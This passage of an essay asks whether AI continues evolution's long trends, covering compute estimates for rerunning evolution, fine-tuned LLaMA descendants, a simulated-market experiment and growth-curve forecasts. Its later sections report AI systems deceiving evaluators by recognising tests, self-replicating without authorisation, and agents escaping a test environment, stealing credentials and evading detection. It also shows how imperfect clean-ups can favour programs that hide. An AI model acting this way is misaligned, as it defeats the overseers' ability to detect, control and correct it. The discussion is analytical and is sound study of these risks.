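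Their estimate starts with insects. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

The rerun has to cover a billion years in one year, so the computer must simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real life. The speed it needs is

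10²⁵ neurons × operations per neuron per second × 10⁹

and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives the total number of operations.

| How the computer models a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Speed needed (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As part of a simplified group | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| As a very simple unit | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
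| With many separately modelled parts | 10 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure matches the table, but the lower one appears to be a mistake. They say that simplified models of groups of neurons could need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the 1,000-operation model. Even the larger reduction leaves one operation per neuron per second, or 10³⁴ operations per second in total. To get 10³¹, we would have to apply the 1,000-fold reduction twice.

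The correction strengthens their conclusion. Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world at the time, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a machine would reach 10³¹ in about 100 years, so their claim that a century of progress would not be enough only just holds. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

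In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used a similar estimate to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Under the evolution anchor, one of her six hypotheses, training such an AI would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed. She assumed that our average ancestor had a brain like a nematode worm's and lived among about 10²¹ others. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of about 10⁴¹ operations.

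Cotra's rate is equivalent to 10²⁵ neurons each performing one operation per second, which matches the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Her total is three times smaller only because she rounds a billion years down to 10¹⁶ seconds. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the 2012 range spans ten orders of magnitude and Cotra's figure happens to fall at the bottom.

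Real training runs use far less computation. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers often keep these figures secret, so newer models may have used more. Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's run. The corrected lower estimate from 2012 is 600 trillion times larger, and the upper one is about 6 × 10²⁴ times larger.

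Data centres are growing quickly, but not nearly enough to change this. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that one Microsoft site could do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If each run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the site would need nearly two trillion years at that rate to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

### Could engineers do it more cheaply?

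Natural selection is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and often take longer to mature, so they can lose out to smaller ones, especially where animals die young and have little time to learn. Much selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and lineages can get stuck with designs that no small change will improve. An engineer could avoid much of this by giving artificial creatures steadily harder tests of reasoning and excluding mutations known to be lethal.

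Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, and that nobody has a good way to narrow this down. About 14 powers of ten would close the gap between Grok 4 and Cotra's anchor. Rerunning evolution might already be feasible or might remain infeasible for generations, and we can't tell which from the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

The estimates also leave out some of the computation. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a computer would have to simulate the world in which animals evolved as well as their brains. Cotra's figures allow about 10,000 operations per second for each worm's brain. Another 10,000 per second for its surroundings would be enough to simulate only a very crude world. Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules might take 10⁶⁰ operations.

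A reply to Sempere on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that the creatures could play fairly simple games for a very long time instead. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve abstract reasoning. But simple games might reward tricks that work nowhere else, and nobody knows how complex a world has to be before general intelligence is an advantage in it. Robots could evolve in the real world, so nobody would have to simulate one, but their trials would have to run in real time, which could take millions of years.

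The computing needed could be much higher still if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. If only one in a million Earth-like planets produces intelligence, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail, and engineers would need about a million reruns to have a good chance of success. The computing estimate therefore depends on the same unresolved question of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

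### What the AI of 2026 shows

AI systems can now write programs, solve difficult mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject. People disagree about whether this amounts to human-level intelligence, partly because the systems still make mistakes that few people would make. Developers built them with machine learning, not by rerunning evolution. Chalmers had listed machine learning among the possible routes to AI, describing it as a system and a learning algorithm that produce intelligence when exposed to the right environment. For language models, that environment was mostly human writing.

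Moravec and McCarthy were each partly right. The computers that train today's models are far more than a billion times as fast as a PDP-10, and neural networks would not have advanced this far without that power. But researchers also needed new ideas for designing and training them, and computing power alone still doesn't guarantee better results. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than some smaller ones.

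Engineers have produced at least many of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, less than a century after the first electronic computers and with a tiny fraction of evolution's estimated computation. This is good evidence for the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty. It is weaker evidence for the premise that intelligence was easy to evolve, because engineers may have succeeded by a method that wasn't available to evolution.

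One such method is backpropagation. Suppose a neural network has a billion connections. An evolutionary algorithm changes some of them at random, runs the network and checks whether its score has improved. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust all billion connections at once, using about twice as much computation as running the network. This is an example of the efficiency gains that Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate, and it means developers don't need to rely on the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

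Comparing a final training run with evolution is unfair, because the run leaves out the experiments AI companies do to find a good design, which also take a lot of computation. But even if these experiments took a thousand times as much computation as Grok 4's training, the total would still be 200 billion times smaller than Cotra's anchor.

The computation in a human childhood is much closer to that used in AI training. Another of Cotra's hypotheses, which Epoch AI calls the lifetime anchor, uses the computation a brain performs while it matures. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Cotra assumes, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much. This fits the view that *Bio Anchors* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and critic of such forecasts, that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between a childhood and all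 of evolution.

But a child is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, while large language models train on trillions. Children also learn from seeing and touching things, but part of the difference probably comes from what they inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, so the inherited plan for the brain can't be very large. It could still have been very hard to find, just as a 20-character password is short but nobody could guess it by trying combinations at random.

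Language models, by contrast, learn by predicting text written by people, whose brains had already evolved and whose ancestors had spent thousands of years developing mathematics, law and science. Learning how proofs work helps a model predict the next line of one, but people had to invent proofs first. A student who learns calculus from a textbook in a year hasn't shown that calculus was easy to discover. Similarly, today's AI shows that a machine can learn much of what evolution and culture found, but it doesn't show how hard those things were to find.

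Some evidence suggests that machines can manage with less help. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and a Japanese form of chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within 24 hours it had outperformed the best existing program in each. But its designers supplied the rules, which determine exactly who has won. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers, but they usually train the models on an enormous amount of human text first.

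The AI of 2026 is therefore evidence that engineers can build very capable machines, but it does little to settle whether intelligence is easy to evolve. A better test would place simple learning programs in an artificial world without human text. If they developed language and improved their tools over generations, that would be strong evidence that intelligence doesn't require extraordinary luck, at least once learning exists.

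The dependence on text also affects premise 3. A species with computers would probably have written a great deal down, but if its members communicated mainly by scent or kept few records, it might need a much harder route to AI. Even for humans, some skills barely appear in writing. People have written far more about physics than about how their fingers tie a shoelace. Moravec noticed in 1976 that computers struggled most with what people do most naturally, such as seeing and common sense. If AI has advanced quickly because it could learn from what people wrote, engineers should find skills that people rarely write about harder to reproduce, at least until they can record them in some other form.

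## Whether AI is itself a new transition in evolution

Engineers didn't need to rerun evolution to build AI, but AI could still have begun to evolve once it existed. If it has, Premise 4, the claim that AI belongs to the same process as life and culture, is much stronger. There is already a good case that AI meets the informational criterion for a major transition. A transition in individuality is harder to show because it requires reproduction.

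We can find out how far AI has got towards a new transition in evolution by asking what gets copied in a system, what the copies inherit, how they vary, what determines which ones leave more copies, and who controls the copying.

### One family of language models

In February 2023 Meta released a set of language models called LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone leaked the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. In March, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions with answers and called the result Alpaca. Another group fine-tuned a larger one on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and called it Vicuna. Many other fine-tuned versions followed.

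People copied a file of weights, and the copies were practically perfect. Alpaca inherited nearly everything LLaMA had learned, including its English. The variation came from the new training examples, which, unlike mutations, were chosen for a purpose by the people who trained the models. Developers also did the selecting, by building further models on the ones they liked and ignoring the rest. People controlled all the copying too, because a file of weights can't do anything until someone runs it.

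The family therefore meets all three conditions for natural selection. Rainey's phrase "persistence without descent" fits a model that a company keeps updating on its own servers, but it doesn't fit Alpaca, which was one of several models derived from the same parent model.

Alpaca also had something like a second parent. It took its weights from Meta's model and some of its manner from an OpenAI model, which had generated Alpaca's training examples. Llama 2, which Meta released that July, did not inherit the first LLaMA's weights. Meta trained it from scratch, reusing and improving the design. Llama 2 is therefore closer to one of Asa Gray's boats than to a puppy, because engineers mostly carry over code and know-how from one major version to the next.

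This is enough to make AI part of cultural evolution, in which people copy designs, alter them and drop the ones that fail. But boats are part of cultural evolution too. To claim more for AI than for boats, a defender of premise 4 has to show that selection shapes AI in ways people don't choose, or that AI can reproduce without people.

### Competition as a selecting force

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection is already doing this. Boudry's blog post *The Selfish Machine* quotes his view that the selecting force is "competitive pressures among corporations and militaries". Suppose one company's assistant asks for permission before each purchase and a rival's doesn't. If customers find the rival's faster, they will switch, and other developers will copy it. AI that acts without permission would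 then spread even if nobody specifically wanted it to. Hendrycks expects such pressures to produce AI with drives to preserve itself, dominate and gather resources.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their 20 agents all ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same sum with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote cost one unit.

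When an agent ran out of money, a program replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was given the rules of the market, and the agents got no feedback.

At the start, agents answered 37% of the sums correctly, so in the first market they lost an average of 215 units a round. In the second market, they wrote about 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round. A typical agent in either market would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. The table shows averages over ten runs, along with a control in which the program removed agents at random.

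| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, prompts came to include orders such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Accuracy collapsed, although nothing in that market penalised it. The model gets sums right more often when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers removed the working and made the answers less accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues describe accuracy and length as correlated traits, as when breeders select animals for one feature and change another by accident.

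The control also became more accurate and wordier. That change wasn't statistically significant, but rewriting alone may tend to make prompts more elaborate. Selection therefore might not have contributed to the longer answers in the first market, although that market ended significantly more accurate than the control.

The experiment supports Hendrycks's mechanism, because market rules changed the agents' behaviour in a way nobody had asked for. It doesn't support his prediction about dominance, because the agents became terse and wrong and had no opportunity to take control of anything. Customers would soon drop a calculator that was right only 10% of the time. The danger is greater for work that customers can't easily check, such as legal research, where a cheap wrong answer can look much like a good one.

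### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Szathmáry, co-author of the 1995 list of major transitions, published *Evolvable AI* with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends and could amount to a new major transition. They distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide which traits count as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and people gradually lose control.

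The clearest example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Its programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time. Parasites soon appeared. These were short programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's. Ray had not designed them, and they spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy.

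Müller and colleagues think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving in this direction. This system takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose those problems and so still decide what counts as success. He is right, and the system is a breeder's tool. But software now does one of the breeder's jobs, because a machine proposes the changes, whereas people chose Alpaca's training examples.

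If AI did start to reproduce by itself, there are good reasons to expect it to evolve quickly. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), AI could pass on what it had learned during its "lifetime" and redesign itself instead of waiting for useful mutations. It might also borrow abilities, much as bacteria can pick up genes from one another. Stuff describes the suggestion that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to survive, find code that provides them and add it to itself. These arguments don't show how likely AI is to start reproducing by itself.

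Evolvable AI would not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of animals far more complex than itself. Self-copying AI would also use electricity and computers that people need.

Imperfect control could make matters worse by favouring programs that evade it, as antibiotics have favoured resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million self-copying programs, of which one in 10,000 can hide. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of those that can hide, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. After three clean-ups, about 93% of the programs can hide. This is why Müller and his co-authors want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralised and complete.

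They propose three kinds of control. Developers would need permission before letting a system copy itself. Regulators would treat variants of a model, including fine-tuned versions, merged models and adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour), as genetic material. Developers would also change what they reward, so that deceptive or uncontrollable systems did worse than honest ones. Complete control is a demanding standard, and it is too late to meet it for leaked weights such as LLaMA's because nobody can recall every copy.

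### The case that people have domesticated AI

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025; abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian, and less like evolution in the wild, as intelligent agents with foresight direct more of it. They compare AI with domestic animals. Dog breeding involves variation, heredity and selection, yet it has made dogs friendlier to people than wolves are. If customers and regulators want obedient AI, fierce competition between companies could make AI more obedient.

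Müller and his co-authors agree with Hendrycks that AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral", reproducing without human supervision. They accept the distinction between breeding and wild evolution, so much of the dispute is about whether breeding is safe and how close AI is to escaping it.

Their main objection is that breeders selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which made no difference to who was in charge. Developers select AI for intelligence, which is what gives people control over animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have been superhuman for decades and are no harder to control than before. The example shows that ability doesn't bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes code and uses the internet has more ways of getting out of control as it improves, whatever the reason it does so.

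They also object that no single breeder is in charge. Hobbyists, companies and criminals can all modify open models, and each may select for something different. Boudry answers that this was true of dogs and crops, which countless farmers bred without a common plan, often unconsciously. He thinks this variety of preferences makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. His argument is good as long as the preferences differ, but nearly everyone who runs AI wants to spend less on computing, and Pilgrim's experiment shows that one shared pressure can change a trait that nobody is watching.

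The disagreement about deception is harder to resolve. Müller and his co-authors say that AI already deceives, which makes it difficult for breeders to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Boudry thinks AI only appears to deceive, because models learn from stories and conversations in which people lie and so produce lies when the context suggests them. Developers then retrain the models, so he thinks selection works against deception.

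A short version of Boudry's criticism appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that the origin of deception doesn't matter, because any deception gives AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain other abilities, including the ability to replicate. They add that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and so could miss rare but catastrophic failures.

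In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs by outward behaviour for thousands of years. He also argues that deception in biology serves an interest. False eyespots on a moth's wings help its genes spread, whereas a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This last claim is too strong. Suppose developers test ten versions of a model, and one behaves well only because it recognises the test. If they release that version and retrain the others, deception has helped it to spread. Retraining could have the same effect as the imperfect clean-ups, by removing the deception that tests detect and leaving the rest. Boudry reasonably asks for evidence that this has happened over many generations, and nobody has provided it, but it could happen while AI remains under human control.

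Müller and colleagues cite two preprints on how close the danger is. They say one found that AI systems can replicate themselves without explicit prompting, and the other showed models copying themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Replication is only part of what evolution requires, because selection cannot act on copies that are identical to the original.

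Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects that some will eventually get loose anyway. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because computer viruses and security software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, and AI would face the same limit only while it relied on people to run power stations and make chips. Boudry admits that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he points out that feral AI, unlike early humans, would have to compete with domesticated AI on our side.

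### Humans and AI as one individual

All these arguments treat AI as separate from us. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers whether humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them together.

Rainey takes this further in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Most accounts of transitions in individuality begin with separate organisms that join. An autogenic transition would begin with something that a lineage produces and later incorporates into its own reproduction. Most such products never lead to a transition. Language and tools, for example, have changed human evolution enormously but haven't created a new kind of individual. Some products instead become separate lineages, such as the infectious cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cells pass from one animal to another.

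A product can also become part of the life cycle of the group that produced it. In Rainey's experiments with bacteria, simple groups gave rise to mutant cells that exploited them. Under the right conditions, those mutants could act as seeds for new groups.

For humans and AI to do something similar, natural selection would have to act on the pair as a unit. Pairs would have to differ, new pairs would have to resemble the ones they came from, and some would have to leave more descendants than others. Rainey considers three routes:

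- **AI that doesn't reproduce.** Large systems could influence which people have children, for instance by shaping how they communicate and make decisions. This would change human evolution, but the pair would still not reproduce as a unit.
- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Separate AI lineages could form partnerships with humans, much as two microbes once formed the complex cell. The partners might have conflicting interests, so something would have to keep cheating in check.
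- **AI that children inherit.** Institutions could give each child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Nobody's DNA would have to change, because a reliable rule for passing on the AI would be enough.

Rainey regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate, but people may replace their AI every two or three years, while a human generation lasts 25 to 30. If each replacement kept 80% of what made the parents' system distinctive, only about 11% would remain after ten replacements. The pair of person and AI would then have very weak heredity by the time the child became a parent. To prevent this, families would have to preserve much more at each replacement than people usually keep from an old phone.

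Businesses would avoid this problem, because they can start new branches within months. They already vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. Rainey suggests that AI could change this by storing a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods in a form that others can copy. A copy could then recruit people and start a similar firm elsewhere. Franchises already do something like this with manuals, and AI might make the copies much more accurate. Such firms would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's instructions.

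Humans might not be in charge of the result. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect us. According to a press release published by idw, a German science news service, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

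Agüera y Arcas sees AI as the next in life's long series of mergers, and thinks this merger is already under way. Humans and machines do depend on each other. Factory-made fertiliser helps grow the food that roughly half of humanity eats, and the factories would stop without people. But mutual dependence doesn't make two things one individual. Many fig trees can be pollinated only by one kind of wasp, and those wasps can breed only in figs, yet biologists count a tree and a wasp as two organisms, each with its own descendants.

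Agüera y Arcas and Rainey could agree on all the facts about AI today and still disagree about whether it is a transition, because Agüera y Arcas judges a partnership by how much it changes the planet, while Rainey judges it by whether it has offspring. Rainey's test is more useful for predicting what selection will do, because selection can adapt a partnership as a whole only if successful partnerships produce more partnerships like themselves.

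### What would change the verdict

By Rainey's standard, no human–AI pair is an evolutionary individual today. Whether AI has become a lineage in its own right is a separate question. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that regulators could test for. All five exist to some degree, but each still involves people.

| Property | Where it exists now | What people still do |
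|---|---|---|
| Making new copies | Tests in which models copied themselves | Make or arrange ordinary copies |
| Passing on changes | Fine-tuned weights, rewritten prompts | Decide what to keep |
| Variation | Fine-tuning, merging, agents that rewrite code | Set up the process and choose much of the data |
| Selection | Markets and benchmarks | Choose the benchmarks and buy the products |
| Access to the outside world | Agents that use browsers and cloud services | Grant access, though some agents have exceeded it |

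These would become uncontrolled evolution if one system combined all five and kept going without people. A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay argues that the line between domesticated and feral AI has already collapsed, because in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the reader, the agents stole credentials and kept setting up short-lived computing environments to avoid detection, which the reader considers a strategy of self-preservation and replication. The incident is strong evidence against the idea that AI will stay where people put it. But it would be evidence of evolution only if the more successful agents had left altered copies that went on to copy themselves.

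Evidence of a new transition would therefore be a population of AI systems that survives for many generations outside human control, with inherited differences that affect how many copies each system leaves. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, adapters and merged models, which would help investigators recognise such a population. For now, AI meets the informational criterion and takes part in cultural evolution, but no one has found such a population, and people still control how AI systems reproduce.

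Evidence that people and AI were becoming a joint individual would have to show that children's AI systems resembled their parents' more than their neighbours' over several generations, and that the differences affected how many children people had. For the transition to be complete, people would also have to lose the ability to reproduce without AI. At present the dependence runs almost entirely the other way, since people can have children without AI, but AI can't last long without people to maintain its computers.

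## Whether long-run trends can predict the pace of AI

A long-run trend could help predict how fast AI will advance even if AI isn't a new kind of organism. Premise 5 is that the trend from life through culture to computers has a bearing on AI's future. People who defend it often appeal to momentum in the first of its three senses, that a trend will persist, and they usually mean the trend of acceleration. For example, cells took billions of years to produce brains, but computers shrank from room-sized to pocket-sized within one working lifetime.

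To turn this into a forecast, someone has to choose a quantity, fit a curve to its past values and extend the curve. Forecasters have tried this with lists of milestones, world population and the size of the world economy.

### Milestones on a chart

Ray Kurzweil's version is the most famous. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he took dozens of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, and plotted how long ago each one happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil concluded that the time between major changes has been shrinking for billions of years. He expects a "singularity" around 2045, when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow.

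The choice of milestones can produce this pattern by itself. Imagine a town where exactly one event worth recording has happened every year for 1,000 years, so the pace of change has never varied. A local historian picks seven of them:

| Event | Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the town | 1,000 | 700 |
| First bridge | 300 | 200 |
| Town hall | 100 | 70 |
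| Railway station | 30 | 20 |
| Hospital | 10 | 7 |
| Cycle path | 3 | 2 |
| Bakery | 1 | – |

Each gap is about a third as long as the one before it, and on Kurzweil's axes the points would lie almost on a straight line. This pattern appears because the historian included more events from recent times and applied a lower standard to them. For example, a bakery that opened 800 years ago would not have made the list. The gaps also shrink to nothing at the time the historian is writing, so a historian who chose events the same way 500 years earlier would have expected the singularity 500 years sooner.

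Accused of choosing events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists, most of them compiled by other people, and got a similar line. This weakens the accusation, but all the compilers were modern and knew far more about the recent past than about the distant past. A fair test would apply one standard of importance to all of history, though nobody has a good way to compare the importance of the eye with that of the telephone.

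Some of the acceleration is surely real, because people can change a design in a day, while natural selection takes generations. But we can't tell from the chart how quickly the pace is rising, or whether it is still rising.

### The population forecast for 2026

World population is at least a number that people can count. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the constants, which make the equation

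N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) describes a version of the model in which every extra billion people adds half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate. A plausible reason for this pattern is that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food allows more children to survive.

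The table compares the curve with what happened. The curve's growth rate in any year is 0.99 / (2026.87 − t).

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

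The actual population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s, so for more than 30 years anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the forecast was, if anything, too low. The problem was visible much sooner in the growth rate, which peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), while the curve required it to keep rising.

The forecast failed because people began to have fewer children. For most of history, a society that produced more food soon had more people to feed. As countries grew richer, healthier and better educated, parents chose smaller families, and extra output went into higher living standards instead. Neither food nor ideas had run out. Nobody could have learned from the 24 estimates that people would change their behaviour in this way.

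Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with newer data and found that a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 fits the years from 1700 to 2000 well. It doesn't fit earlier history, because around 1693 population growth became about four times as fast as the older curve implied. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. So the hyperbola was not a law of human history even before population growth stopped following it.

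Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This looks doubtful too. In the figures he uses, the population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and it has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it would pass his peak several years before 2030. The United Nations expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

### One curve for the world economy

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied a similar curve to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He preferred GWP to population because he thinks it better reflects the capacity to innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $74 trillion in 2019.

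Without its random part, the equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

Here Y is GWP, dY/dt is how fast it is changing, and s, B and δ are constants estimated from the data. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B + δ. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Roodman then adds random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, and lets each shock affect everything that follows.

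The figures he gives for the best-fitting smooth curve imply that B is about 0.56. The growth rate then rises by nearly half whenever the economy doubles, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the last. If one doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 6.8 and the one after takes 4.6. An endless series of these doublings would take 31 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Roodman ran the random version forward from 2019 thousands of times. The median date at which GWP became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) gives the same median.

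He doesn't believe the economy will become infinite. He thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than a century or two of fairly steady growth suggests, and could surge or collapse. When he added natural resources to a related model, growth used them up and output crashed.

Standard economics offers some support for the equation. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles the first three, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, it gets twice as much from the doubled inputs, and output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, it can next add four units of each input instead of one. Every input then triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, from four units to 36. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate,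 whatever the economy spends on research.

The model has done less well at predicting data it was not fitted to. Roodman tested this by fitting it to the data before a given date and using it to predict output at the next one. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near or above the top of the predicted range, because the model didn't predict the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicted. The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 8.5% a year in 2026, but the world economy is growing at about 3%. World population growth also fell below the rate implied by the 1960 curve well before population itself fell below the curve.

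The older data are also very uncertain. If the world had 200 million people in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500, the population doubled about every 1,300 years. If it had 300 million in the year 1, which is within the range of published estimates, it doubled about every 2,600 years. An error of that size could create or hide an acceleration. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman concedes that the data are so poor that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than an argument in words.

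### A sequence of growth modes

A single curve treats farming and industry as bumps on a smooth path. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead divides history into periods that each had their own constant doubling time. He uses world product for the human periods and the size of the largest animal brain for the one before. These are the figures from the version of the model that he preferred in a May 2000 revision:

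| Growth mode | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The economy has never actually doubled every 6.3 years. Hanson explains that industry was still taking over from the older economy, and he combines the two with the formula

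C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a controls how abrupt the change is. A large a gives a sudden switch and an a near zero gives a very slow one. His estimate is 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which helped farmers produce more.

Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth about as much as one of the earlier changes did. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days within the next century.

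The date is even less certain than the speed. If the industrial mode ended after the economy had grown by as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson fitted his model to data that stopped in 1900, it estimated industry's doubling time almost exactly, but it put the full arrival of industry 40 years later than fitting it to the complete data did.

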